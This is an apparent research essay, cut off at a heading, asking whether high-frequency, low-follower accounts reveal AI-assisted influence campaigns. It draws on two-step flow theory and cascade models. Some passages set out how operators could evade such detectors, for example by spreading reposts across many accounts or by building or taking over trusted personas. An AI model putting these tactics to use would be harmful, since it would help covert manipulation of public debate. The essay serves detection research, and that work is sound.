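# Can accounts that post often to few followers reveal AI-generated influence campaigns?

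## The detection idea and the terms it uses

An influence campaign is an organised effort to shift opinion or debate through accounts that hide who runs them or that they act together. Its operator is the person, firm or state body that runs it. Operators have adopted generative AI quickly. Every covert network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers Facebook and Instagram, used it in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the campaigns' effect on public opinion as an open question. The definition depends on what the operator is trying to do, so it includes campaigns that persuade nobody.

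Reading posts one at a time is a poor way to find AI-generated influence campaigns when AI can write each post from scratch. In *IO Factory*, a framework for simulating such campaigns, Schroeder (2026) argues that they cannot be identified from isolated messages. Much detection work looks at how accounts behave instead. One proposal is to search for accounts that post or repost very often but have few followers.

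### One busy account

A hypothetical account has 40 followers and reposts other people's posts about a single political issue 300 times a day. What can an observer infer from it?

A low follower count is almost no evidence that an account belongs to an influence campaign, because having only forty followers is ordinary. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that the network's median user had 3 followers before it opened to the public and 4 afterwards. In Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, which tracked accounts over the summer of 2021, the less active three quarters of users had a median of 29.

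The 300 reposts a day are much less ordinary. Pew's most active quarter of users produced a median of 65 tweets a month, or about two a day. The invented account reposts 9,000 times a month, or once every three minutes over fifteen waking hours a day. In 2017 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, an Atlantic Council group that investigates online disinformation, published *#BotSpot*, a guide to spotting fake accounts. The guide treated 72 posts a day as suspicious and more than 144 as highly suspicious, and cited an Oxford benchmark of 50. These are rules of thumb from one platform as it was nine years ago, but 300 is more than twice the highest of them.

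An observer who knows that the account is unusual still doesn't know whether a person or a program is doing the reposting, who (if anyone) is giving the orders, or whether other accounts are following the same orders. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), which used about 4.43 billion reposts on X, also found that behaviour alone cannot separate spam, promotion and political manipulation from the habits of an enthusiast. To tell them apart, the team had to look at what the accounts were boosting.

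### Audience, reach and cascades

A repost shares someone else's post with one's own followers. An account's posting rate is the number of posts, reposts and replies it makes per day. Its audience is the people who would ordinarily see them. Outsiders can rarely observe who sees a post, so researchers usually use the follower count instead. That count can be too high, because some followers never log in, or too low, because a platform's recommendation system may show a post to people who follow neither the account nor anyone who reposted it.

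Reach is the number of distinct people who see a post, and it can be small even when the number of reposts is large. If all 40 followers saw all 300 reposts, the account would generate 12,000 views a day but reach only 40 people. X users can widen this gap by undoing a repost and making it again, which puts the same post back into the same followers' timelines. In the year of data examined, one account repeated its repost of a single post 4,437 times. Toya and colleagues therefore counted the distinct accounts that reacted to a post separately from the total number of reactions.

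A post can spread beyond the account's 40 followers in two ways. The first is a cascade, the chain of people who pass on or adopt something one after another. A follower reposts the post, then one of that follower's followers does, and so on. The second is through the platform's ranking system. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe older campaigns as inflating both the frequency of content and the engagement with it so that ranking algorithms would show it more widely. A repost that none of the 40 followers notices could still help a post spread this way, because it adds to the post's repost count.

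### Amplifiers and coordination

An amplifier is an account that mainly boosts other accounts' posts by reposting, replying or liking. DFRLab earlier listed activity, anonymity and amplification as its main signs of a political bot. Its leading example was a pro-Kremlin account that averaged 705 posts a day and whose last 200 posts included 195 reposts. Amplifiers that use AI can look different. Meta removed a network run from Israel, probably for paying clients, in which clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant-sounding comments under the posts of a few main accounts. The operators called this "Mother-Child".

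The term "amplifier" describes what an account does, regardless of how often it does it or how large its audience is. A film star who only reposts charity appeals is therefore an amplifier. The detection proposal targets a narrower category, the small frequent account, which posts often to a small audience.

Coordination is behaviour across several accounts that is more similar or more closely timed than independent users would produce. It is a property of a group, so examining one account cannot reveal it. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts may appear normal individually and be detectable only by how closely they resemble each other.

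Coordination does not imply deceit either. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, gives the example of teenagers who organised on TikTok in June 2020 to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then not turn up. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this under its rules, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. Fan clubs and protest movements also coordinate routinely. The definition of a campaign therefore includes hiding, although platforms apply their definitions unevenly. Google and Twitter classed a Chinese propaganda effort known as Spamouflage as an influence or information operation, while Reddit reviewed its share of the same effort, found the content poor and one-sided, and decided that it broke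 no rules. These disagreements affect which accounts appear on platforms' takedown lists, and therefore the results of any detection method tested against those lists.

### Automated, AI-written, or part of a campaign

People often call an account a bot without distinguishing whether software operates it, whether AI wrote its text, and whether it belongs to a campaign. Any combination of answers is possible.

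Evidence of automation comes largely from timing. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) describes a test from research on Moltbook, a platform populated by AI agents. The test uses the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts (their standard deviation divided by their average). An account that reposts exactly every 180 seconds scores close to 0. Events that arrive at random, at a steady average rate, score about 1, and someone who reposts in long bursts at breakfast and bedtime scores higher. Low variation suggests a schedule but reveals little about motive, since many harmless accounts post poetry or photographs automatically. An account can also switch between human and automatic operation.

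High volume alone is weaker evidence of automation than it looks. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) matched accounts to US voter records and found that 2,107 registered voters accounted for 80% of the fake news shared by a panel of 664,391 around the 2020 election. It estimates that at most 7.1% of the 2,107 were bots. Three quarters of the group's posts were reposts, apparently made by hand. Its members averaged about 16 links to political news a day, but those links were only part of what they posted, so the study doesn't show whether anyone keeps up 300 reposts a day by hand.

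The invented account writes no text, so there is nothing to check for AI authorship. AI could have written the posts it boosts, or could be choosing which ones to boost, and a program that inspects the account's own words would miss both. AI-written text can also be legitimate. Schroeder and colleagues mention openly disclosed tools that help people take part in politics across a language barrier. The phrase "AI-generated campaign" is also imprecise. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves the word "swarm" for several AI agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to feedback and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. It distinguishes swarms from automated botnets, coordinated fake personas, and campaigns that people run with AI as a writing aid.

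A detector is meant to find accounts that belong to a campaign, and automation is a poor guide to whether they do. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared how coordinated accounts were with how automated they appeared to a standard bot-scoring tool, and found almost no correlation. Some AI-assisted campaigns also do much of their work without accounts that post often to few followers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two that worked through fake journalists and a think tank.

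A high posting rate is therefore most directly a sign of automation. The proposal treats a high posting rate combined with few followers as evidence of a campaign, and that inference needs an argument.

### The pattern and the premises behind it

Sorting accounts by audience and posting rate gives four kinds, all of them familiar.

| | Low posting rate | High posting rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Large audience** | A novelist with 200,000 followers who posts when a book comes out | A national news outlet that posts every few minutes |
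| **Small audience** | Someone who follows friends and football scores and posts on birthdays | A fan who spends every evening reposting mentions of one band |

Most people belong in the bottom-left cell. The median user in Pew Research Center's less active group posted nothing in a typical month. The invented account sits in the bottom-right cell, beside the fan. No natural boundary separates the cells. DFRLab's benchmarks offer several possible cutoffs for posting rate, and no comparable convention defines a small audience. Some accounts will therefore land in the suspicious cell only because of where the analyst draws the lines.

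The case for expecting campaign accounts in that cell rests on five premises.

1. A campaign needs accounts that pass its messages on.
2. Accounts with real audiences are costly, so the campaign uses many small ones.
3. Small accounts make up for their small audiences by posting often.
4. Few genuine users both post often and have a small audience.
5. The operator cannot cheaply change the pattern.

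The first premise matches the approach many researchers already take. *ALETHEIA* (2025), which presents a system for detecting troll accounts, calls boosting one of the most effective ways to spread a narrative and says that most detection systems are built around resharing patterns. The main alternative to boosting is to pay for distribution. Doppelganger, which Meta considers the most persistent Russian campaign, runs advertisements on Meta's platforms without building an audience there.

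For the second, an operator can buy a working account cheaply, but it comes without an audience. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of what sellers charge to verify fake accounts on more than 500 platforms, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*, reported prices as low as 8 cents. According to *Understanding the Communist Party of China's Information Operations* (2021), the accounts in one Chinese state-linked network on Twitter mostly drew attention to accounts outside the network, and even the best-followed had too few followers to pass for influencers.

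People who argue for the third premise usually multiply the number of accounts by how often each one posts. In *Amplifiers* (2019), a blog post about high-volume pro-Trump accounts, the Washington think tank NDN pointed out that 100 accounts tweeting 500 times a day produce 50,000 tweets a day. The calculation is right, but it doesn't show how many people see the tweets or whether seeing the same thing again has any effect.

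Pew's figures give the fourth premise some initial support. People who post more tend to have more followers: the most active quarter of users had a median of 230, compared with 29 for everyone else. Someone who posts constantly to almost no one doesn't fit that pattern. But on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, even a small percentage could be a great many people.

The fifth premise is in tension with the second. Suppose the operator of the invented account learns that 300 reposts a day attracts attention. The operator could split them among ten accounts making 30 each, all of which would fall below every DFRLab benchmark. The cheaper small accounts are, the less this costs. So the proposal works only if accounts are cheap enough that operators prefer many small ones to a few large ones, but something else, perhaps the labour of running them or the risk that a platform links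 them, stops operators from using more.

### How to score a detector

Three quantities describe how well any such method performs. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to a campaign. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, and recall is the share of campaign accounts that the method flags. A method can do well on precision or recall and badly on the other. For example, flagging every account on the platform gives perfect recall but a precision equal to the base rate.

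If campaigns do rely on small accounts that post often, the method will have high recall for as long as it is impractical for operators to change tactics. Precision depends on how rare the pattern is among genuine users and on the base rate. When campaign accounts are very scarce, the method can flag more genuine users than campaign accounts, even if only a small fraction of genuine users fit the pattern.

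Nobody has a good figure for the base rate. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users worldwide at the end of 2025, but that figure includes scammers and spammers as well as influence campaigns. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last three months of that year. By comparison, the Israeli network with the "Mother-Child" system had 215 accounts on Facebook and 1,044 on Instagram.

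### Where diffusion research comes in

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about how messages travel between people, which social scientists were studying long before social media existed, in a field called diffusion research. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld's two-step flow theory, from the 1950s, gives a central role to the people whom others look to for opinions. Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds later argued that large cascades depend mostly on a critical mass of easily influenced people. These two views lead to different expectations about what an operator gains from an account with 40 followers, and about whether 300 reposts a day can make up for having so few.

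## Opinion leaders and the two-step flow of communication

The two-step flow was first proposed, with little elaboration, near the end of a book about the 1940 US presidential election. A team led by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had interviewed a panel of voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the campaign, so that they could ask anyone who changed their mind why. The study helped displace what researchers called the "hypodermic" model, in which the mass media inject opinions directly into an isolated and passive public.

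Few of the Erie County respondents changed their opinions. Constancy of opinion was about ten times as common as conversion, according to *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957). Those who changed credited other people as often as radio or newspapers, according to *His Master's Voice* (Katz, 2022), the text of a 2018 lecture. A 1943 memorandum in Columbia University's archives, quoted in *The Women Who Proposed Two-Step Flow* (Herrero, 2025), suggests that other people played a larger role. In it, Helen Schneider, a graduate student working through the data, told Lazarsfeld that most people who gave reasons for changing said a relative, friend or colleague had convinced them.

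*The People's Choice* (1944), by Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, proposed that ideas often pass from radio and print to "opinion leaders" (the first step), who pass them on to less active people (the second). The evidence for the second step was thin because respondents classed themselves as giving or receiving influence, and nobody interviewed the people they had talked with.

### The Decatur study

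Macfadden Publications, a magazine publisher, funded a better test and had a commercial interest in the theory being right. The readers of its magazine *True Story* were mostly women with little schooling and low incomes, so advertisers took little interest in it. If every social class had its own opinion leaders, and those leaders read magazines, an advertisement in *True Story* might influence many women who never bought a copy. Kollár (2015), in *Decatur*, recounts that the company paid $20,000 on the one condition that the study cover only women.

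Lazarsfeld's team listed 28 Midwestern cities of 50,000 to 80,000 people, dropped the suburban ones, compared the remaining 18 on 36 social indicators and chose Decatur, Illinois, as the most typical. Interviewers questioned a random sample of 718 women over 16, starting in June 1945 and returning in August. They asked about household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* reported the results in 1955.

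The team identified opinion leaders in two ways. The first relied on the women's own accounts. A woman counted as a leader on a topic if she said in both interviews that someone had recently asked her for advice about it, or if she said so in only one but believed that people consulted her more than they consulted other women.

In the second way, an interviewer asked a woman whether she had recently changed her opinion, bought a new brand or altered her style of dress, and who had influenced her. The team then tried to interview the person she named. It also followed up people whom the women said they had influenced. *Media Sociology* (Gitlin, 1978), a critique of the whole research tradition, gives the shares who agreed with the role that someone else had assigned them.

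| Topic | Named as having influenced someone, and agreed | Named as having been influenced, and agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Household shopping | 71% | 57% |
| Fashion | 61% | 56% |
| Public affairs | 37% | 38% |

In Decatur, most people confirmed accounts of personal influence about coffee or hairstyles, but more than three in five did not confirm those about politics. Katz and Lazarsfeld suggested that the men who gave most of the political advice may have been poor informants. Katz (2015), in *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?*, adds that influence can go unnoticed, as when someone copies a friend without the friend knowing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the unconfirmed influence occurred, so the Decatur evidence is weakest on politics, the topic closest to influence campaigns.

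The study is more informative about who the leaders were. They came from every level of society. On shopping, 27% of high-status women were leaders, compared with 21% of low-status women. About two thirds of the shopping leaders had the same status as the woman they had advised. Women who had more than seven friends and belonged to at least one organisation were two and a half times as likely to be shopping leaders as the least sociable women. Leaders also followed the media more closely than the people they influenced, which is the basis for the theory's first step.

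### What "opinion leader" means

Katz and Lazarsfeld defined opinion leaders as "the individuals who were likely to influence other persons in ...". Watts and Dodds (2007) quote this definition in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* and explain that heads of organisations, newspaper columnists, critics and media personalities don't qualify by position alone, because they exert their influence through an institution or a mass medium. Their example is Oprah Winfrey. Whether she sways public opinion is a question about media influence, while the two-step flow concerns influence between people who deal with each other directly.

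Having many followers therefore does not by itself make an account an opinion leader. A film star with four million followers is an opinion leader if her sister asks her how to vote, but her followers are irrelevant to that exchange.

According to Watts and Dodds, classic studies counted people as influential if they directly influenced more than three or four peers, and later market research raised the threshold to as many as 14. The invented account from the previous section, which has 40 followers and makes 300 reposts a day, has a large enough audience to qualify by either standard, but it may have no followers who care about the views it shares.

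Leadership can also depend on the subject. In Decatur, young women led on fashion but were less involved in political advice. Other studies have found the same people leading in several areas, and Katz treats the matter as unsettled. An account whose followers trust it about school closures might have little influence on them about foreign policy.

### Gitlin's critique

The strongest evidence in Gitlin's critique comes from *Personal Influence* itself. The women in the study could remember no personal contact involved in 58% of their changes of opinion on public affairs between June and August. Gitlin argues that this discredits the two-step flow and fits the old hypodermic model. Katz and Lazarsfeld reported the figure but kept their general conclusion. Gitlin says they did so because they treated politics and shopping as the same kind of decision.

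The figure rules out a strong version of the theory, in which people normally change their minds through conversation. It doesn't establish the hypodermic model, because the remaining 42% of changes involved a remembered contact, and a woman who recalled no conversation may have forgotten one. The results for shopping were similar, and Kollár reports that personal influence played a part in about a third of switches to new products.

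Gitlin also objects to counting influence only where somebody changed her mind. A woman who wavered in July but returned to her old opinion by August would have counted as uninfluenced, even if a newspaper or a neighbour had persuaded her to return to it. The criticism is fair, but the method could miss the influence of friends as easily as that of the media.

Gitlin also questions where the leaders got their ideas. To find general experts on public affairs, the interviewers asked each woman whether she knew someone who kept up with the news and whom she could trust to explain it. This question almost guaranteed that the people named would be attentive followers of the media. Gitlin compares the study to research on how streets affect death rates during a flood, when the streets carry the water but don't cause the drowning. Katz partly concedes the point ("Perhaps so") and replies that later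 researchers see the opinion leader as a critic who interprets media messages and may protect a group from them. He acknowledges that those later ideas are mostly untested.

The dispute matters to an operator. If trusted people mainly relay what reaches them, a campaign can target their sources instead of targeting them directly. The fake journalists and think tank that OpenAI described in October 2026 suit that approach. Supplying trusted people with material achieves less if they filter it and argue back.

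Follow-up studies did not settle the matter. In his own review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". In 1978, Gitlin wrote that most of the replications had contradicted or severely qualified it. Part of the trouble is that the original hypothesis was that ideas "often" travel through opinion leaders, which is hard to refute and has reasonable evidence behind it. The claim that they usually do is much bolder, and the Decatur study doesn't support it for politics.

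### More than two steps, or only one

Real chains of influence are often longer than two steps. Watts and Dodds cite a 1987 study by Brown and Reingen in which 90% of recommendation chains went beyond one step and 38% involved at least four people, even though the population was fairly small. Influence also runs in both directions, and both leaders and followers get information from the media and from each other.

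Katz, James Coleman and Herbert Menzel reached similar conclusions in a study of doctors. They interviewed the relevant doctors in four Midwestern towns, asked them to name their closest colleagues, and used pharmacy records rather than memory to find the date on which each first prescribed a new antibiotic. Doctors named by many colleagues tended to adopt the drug earliest. Adoption accelerated after a tipping point among doctors whom at least one colleague had named as a friend, but not among isolated doctors. Doctors first heard about the drug from the company's representative, then exchanged opinions with colleagues, and found confirmation in a journal article.

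By 2018 Katz had revised the theory. He thought that two steps were probably too few, that the roles of influencer and influenced were mostly interchangeable, and that influence tended to come from equals. The revised theory drops the fixed class of leaders but still includes the claim that people are swayed by others with whom they have some relationship. The operator of an influence campaign has to account for that claim under either version of the theory.

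Bennett and Manheim proposed a more radical revision in 2006, called the one-step flow. As Katz summarises it, new media tailor messages so closely to each person that nobody needs an opinion leader to interpret them. Katz disagreed, arguing that people still want help with complicated messages. In his 2018 lecture he was less sure, and called the status of the two-step hypothesis on social media "still unclear". Some researchers held that trends now start with bloggers, celebrities or almost anyone, while others held that stories still begin in the headlines and that a few attentive people start the sharing.

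A one-step flow would help a small account only if the platform's recommendation system showed its posts to the people most likely to respond. The account's standing and follower count would then matter much less. But persuasion would depend on how well the message matched the reader, and posting the same thing 300 times does not improve the match.

Even if opinion leaders influence the people around them, the two-step flow also doesn't explain how that influence adds up to a change of opinion across a town or a country. Watts and Dodds stress this gap most, and the next section describes their formal test of the idea.

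### What the theory predicts about the busy account

In the Decatur study, a woman counted as an opinion leader if other people asked her for advice, regardless of how much she talked. By the same reasoning, if none of the invented account's 40 followers would think of asking its opinion, 300 reposts a day should persuade very few of them, and 900 should persuade few more. This counts against the third premise of the detection proposal, that small accounts make up for their small audiences by posting often.

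An operator who believed the theory would spend money on reaching people through someone they trust. The operator could win over a trusted person, who would then pass on the message in her own words, or run a persona that takes part in a group for months until members start to consult it. A cheaper tactic, covered in a later section, is to reply to trusted people where their friends will see the replies.

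None of these looks much like an account that posts often to few followers. A courted user is genuine, so a detector should not flag her. An operator running a patient persona has good reason to post at an ordinary rate and spend time in conversation. The detection method would therefore have poor recall against operators who applied the two-step flow. The theory supports the first premise, that campaigns need somebody to pass their messages on, but it also implies that accounts bought in bulk are unsuited to that role.

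Accounts that post often to few followers could still help a campaign at the first step, by getting material to opinion leaders. In Decatur, opinion leaders got more of their material from the media than other people did. If thousands of reposts push a post up a platform's rankings until a trusted person sees it, the reposting accounts play the same role that radio and newspapers did in 1940. The accounts don't need to be trusted themselves, because the person who passes the post on is. Lazarsfeld and Katz did their research before platforms ranked posts, so it can't show how often this happens.

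New issues are another possible exception. In a later passage that Gitlin quotes, Klapper argued that the media are extremely effective at creating opinions where people have none. A few months before Fidel Castro took power, probably fewer than 2% of Americans knew his name, and a year later they knew a great deal about him and largely agreed in their view of him. Friends and neighbours had no settled opinion to offer in the meantime. Many posts from strangers, if they reached people, might likewise shape opinion more in the first days of an unfamiliar crisis than in a decades-old argument about abortion.

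### The trusted account with few followers

Suppose a second account also has 40 followers and makes 300 reposts a day. It belongs to a retired nurse who reposts medical news, and her followers are nearly all neighbours on one housing estate who ask her which health stories to believe. She is an opinion leader by Katz and Lazarsfeld's definition, and quite possibly a more effective one than a health influencer who has 100,000 followers but has never met anyone on the estate.

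She has the same follower count and posting rate as the first account, so a detector that relied on those numbers would flag her too. If it also used follower count to measure influence, it would rate her influence as very low. A later section examines whether people like her appear in Twitter data. The Decatur results give some reason to expect them, since leaders there came from every social level and mostly advised people like themselves.

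Her example also shows how an account that posts often to few followers could be dangerous. An operator who bought or stole her account, or spent a year building one like it, would have the trust that the first account lacks. The high posting rate would help the detector only by luck, because the operator could cut it to ten posts a day without losing the neighbours' confidence.

Katz suggested in 2015 that researchers first find out who talks to whom about what, and look for influential people later. That would help here, because the nurse answers questions from her neighbours, while the first account may go for months without a reply. But an observer would have to see the conversations, and neighbours may well ask their questions by private message or in person.

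## Easily influenced people and the Watts–Dodds model of cascades

Watts and Dodds used computer simulations to test whether large changes of opinion require influentials, the minority of people who directly influence many more peers than average. Under most of the conditions they tried, a large cascade needed a critical mass of easily influenced people in contact with one another, and who started it made little difference.

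Because of the model's assumptions, its main result supports the detection proposal much less than it appears to, although the result seems to favour looking for small accounts over widely followed ones.

### How the model works

The model builds on one that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, retell his example of a crowd on the brink of a riot. One person will riot unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on, until the whole crowd is rioting. Now suppose the person who would have joined after seeing three rioters needs to see four instead. The riot stops at three people, even though only one person in the crowd has changed.

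In Granovetter's version everyone watches everyone else. Watts and Dodds assumed instead that each person pays attention to only a few others. Their basic simulation goes like this:

1. Each of 10,000 people has to choose between two options, A and B. All of them start with A.
2. The program links people at random. A link means influence on the issue in question, so a colleague whose politics someone ignores doesn't count as a contact. The average number of contacts is a setting that the researchers vary.
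3. Each person has a threshold, written φ. She switches to B as soon as the share of her contacts who have chosen B is at least φ, and never before.
4. One person, picked at random, switches to B for reasons outside the model.
5. Any contacts whose thresholds this meets also switch, then any of their contacts, until nobody else does.
6. The program builds a new population and starts again. After many runs, the researchers compare the sizes of the cascades.

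Watts and Dodds defined influentials as the top 10% of people, ranked by how many others they directly influenced. They called a cascade "global" if it reached more than 1,000 of the 10,000 people. Most other cascades died out within a step or two.

Their main illustration uses an average threshold of 0.18. At that threshold, one adopting contact is enough to persuade anyone with at most five contacts, since one in five is 20% but one in six is only 16.7%. These are the easily influenced people. Someone with eight contacts needs two adopters (25%). Other thresholds make cascades more or less likely, but Watts and Dodds found that they barely affect the comparison between influentials and everyone else.

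Some evidence suggests that people follow rules of this kind. Watts and Dodds cite a laboratory experiment by Latané and L'Herrou in which people tried to guess the majority choice of a 24-person group. A threshold of one half described their behaviour well.

### The cascade window

When everyone has the same threshold, well-connected people are harder to influence, because each contact is a smaller share of their total. With a threshold of 0.18, someone with 50 contacts adopts only after nine of them have.

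Well-connected people can stop a cascade. Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, simulated networks of 2,000 people where a few hubs held many of the links, with a threshold of 0.22. The average cascade reached 0.28% of the population. When the best-connected tenth were allowed to tip after a single contact, with no other change, the average rose to 96.5%. Removing those people instead raised it only to 18.7%, because their links disappeared too.

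A global cascade therefore needs easily influenced people who have others to pass the idea to. If people have very few contacts, nearly everyone is easily influenced, but the idea soon runs out of new people to reach. If they have a great many, the idea could spread widely, but one adopter is rarely enough to influence anyone. Large cascades happen only between these extremes, in a range Watts called the cascade window.

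Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out where the window begins and ends. Imagine following a link from someone who has just adopted. If the person at the other end has k contacts and k is at most five, she adopts too, and then has k − 1 other people to pass the idea to. If she has more than five, the chain stops there for the time being. The average number of new people exposed at each step is

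Σ k(k − 1)pₖ / z,

where z is the average number of contacts, pₖ is the share of people who have k contacts, and the sum runs up to k = 5. A cascade can become global if this number exceeds one. In the basic random network it comes to 0.98 when people average one contact, 1.94 when they average three and 0.91 when they average six. The window therefore runs from an average of just over one contact to just under six.

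Inside the window, once the connected group of easily influenced people has adopted, people who need several adopting contacts start to have them and adopt too. In Watts's simulations, successful cascades eventually reached nearly everyone connected by a chain of links. Near the window's upper edge, they were enormous but very rare. In one set of 1,000 trials, only one global cascade occurred, and nothing about its starting point distinguished it from the other 999. In Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced*, Dodds compared the process to a forest fire, whose size is not attributed to the strength of the spark, since the same match would have done nothing in the rain.

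### Why influentials add so little

When people had three contacts on average, the influentials directly influenced about six people each, twice the average, but the cascades they started were barely larger than average.

A formula from Watts helps explain this. A starter with k contacts sets off a global cascade with a probability of roughly 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ, where S is the share of the population that belongs to the connected group of easily influenced people. This is the chance that at least one contact belongs to the group. If S is 50%, a starter with three contacts succeeds 87.5% of the time and a starter with six succeeds 98.4% of the time, so doubling the contacts raises the chance by only about an eighth. If S is 1%, the figures are 3.0% and 5.9%, so doubling the contacts nearly doubles the chance.

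This fits the simulations, where influentials had their clearest advantage near the edges of the window. Even there, their advantage was usually less than proportional to the number of people they directly influenced, except in a narrow strip near the upper edge.

Influentials could also have mattered by joining a cascade early and helping it spread. Early adopters were more influential than average in sparse networks, where people averaged 1.5 contacts, but less influential than average in dense networks, where people averaged 5.75. They were not as influential as the most influential 10% of people in either type of network.

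### Changing the assumptions

An obvious objection is that influence in the basic model is too equal. Watts and Dodds therefore kept the average at three contacts but allowed much greater variation, so that the most influential person reached 119 people instead of 12. They called such people hyperinfluentials. The study's strongest evidence that influentials matter comes from the sparse edge of the window, where influentials in these networks started cascades more than ten times as large as average, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people.

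But influentials in the unequal networks started smaller cascades, on average, than ordinary people did in the more equal ones. With influence concentrated in a few people, the easily influenced had less of it and were worse at passing ideas on. Watts and Dodds also knew of no study showing that anyone had directly influenced more than 100 people.

Another variant sorted people into groups, to reflect workplaces, clubs and families. Cascades could happen under a wider range of conditions, and influentials generally mattered even less. In some tightly grouped networks, influentials started smaller cascades than average people did, because they tended to belong to groups full of other influentials, who were hard to influence.

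The most drastic change replaced the threshold rule with the SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered) model from the study of disease. Each encounter with an "infected" person has a fixed chance of passing the idea on, regardless of what anyone else has done, and infected people eventually recover. Having many contacts now makes a person easier to reach, so the cascade window has no upper limit. Influentials still had only a modest advantage as starters, never in proportion to their direct influence, because average people now started large cascades too. Hyperinfluentials did become important as very early adopters when the network was sparse.

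Watts and Dodds thought the conditions that favour influentials were fairly uncommon, but they didn't claim to have refuted the idea of influentials. They called their models "neither realistic nor exhaustive" and said that only evidence from real networks could settle the question.

### Later evidence on hubs

*The Influence “Paradox”* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026) reviews field experiments that recruited well-connected people to spread health advice or new practices. This worked well in some experiments, but in others it did no better than choosing people at random, and occasionally did worse.

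Differences among hubs may be part of the explanation. In 2009 Goldenberg and colleagues distinguished innovative hubs, who adopt early, from follower hubs, who adopt later. Innovative hubs affected how fast a product spread, while follower hubs had little effect on speed but strongly affected how many people eventually adopted it, because the majority didn't trust innovators. Watts and Dodds gave everyone's influence the same weight once they had adopted, so their model couldn't produce this result.

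In a 2012 Facebook experiment, Aral and Walker measured influence and susceptibility separately. They found that influential people were less susceptible to influence than others, which agrees with the threshold model and conflicts with the SIR model. They also found that influential people clustered together. Such clustering held cascades back in the grouped networks that Watts and Dodds simulated, but Aral and Walker thought that influential people with influential friends might help a product spread.

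News of a job vacancy can spread after one exposure, but people may want to hear from several contacts before they join a risky protest or give up a familiar habit. Damon Centola and Michael Macy called the second kind of spread complex contagion in 2007. This kind works best where friends know one another, because the same person then hears from several of them, while a hub with thousands of unconnected followers gives each of them only one source.

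Hsiao and Christakis tested what this means for hubs. They simulated 100 people with an average of seven contacts and a threshold of 15%, and had the ten best-connected adopt first. Everyone adopted in a random network, but only slightly more than half did when links were concentrated on a few hubs. They then reanalysed a trial that had promoted multivitamins and chlorine for drinking water in Honduran villages. Where the trial had recruited the best-connected villagers, chlorine did worse in villages whose ties were more concentrated on a few people. Multivitamins showed no such pattern.

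The simulation is more convincing than the field data. Hsiao and Christakis treated chlorine use as the behaviour that needed more reinforcement because fewer people took it up, but low uptake has other possible causes. They also had only nine villages for each product. Still, the results agree with Watts and Dodds that the shape of the network can matter more than the popularity of the people who start a cascade.

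*Influential Networks* (Centola, 2019) reports that online news stories passed readily from accounts with over 100,000 followers to their immediate contacts, but that the accounts' influence dropped steeply after that first step. The stories then depended on less influential people to pass them along.

The best direct evidence about thresholds on a platform comes from a study of protests in Spain in May 2011. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) followed 87,569 Twitter users. For each user, they calculated the share of followed accounts that had already posted about the protests when the user first did. The shares ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, with peaks at 0 and at one half. These shares probably overestimate the users' thresholds, since someone who was ready to join at 10% might not have opened Twitter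 until the share had reached 50%.

Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues found that the people who joined early had no typical position in the network, as Watts and Dodds would expect. But the users who started the longest chains of messages tended to be near its core. The researchers could not separate influence from the tendency of like-minded people to follow one another, so some users may have joined for the same reasons as their contacts rather than because of them.

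### When people also hear from outside the network

In all of these simulations, people learn about an idea only from their contacts. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels*, of advertising, relaxed that assumption. In their model, the probability that someone adopts at a given step is

α + β × (the share of her contacts who have adopted),

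where α stands for advertising, news coverage and other outside influence, and β for the influence of contacts.

Without advertising (α = 0), an idea reached half of a 1,000-person network more than twice as fast when it started with the most central person as when it started with a random one. A little advertising removed most of that advantage. The advantage fell sharply when α was 0.26% of the reference level, which is the strength at which advertising alone saturates the network within 100 steps in half of the runs. Above 3%, almost none of the advantage was left. It also collapsed in two networks of real emails and in a network of 532,325 Twitter accounts.

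Rossman and Fisher measured speed, whereas Watts and Dodds mostly measured size, so the two results support each other but are not the same. Rossman and Fisher's finding is also strongest for a single starter. With several well-chosen starters, the advantage was much smaller to begin with but survived outside influence better.

A recommendation system that shows posts to strangers would act much like α. If so, an operator who can get posts recommended or buys advertisements has little reason to target hubs. The model doesn't show whether reposts by small accounts can get a post recommended.

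### From the model to a detector

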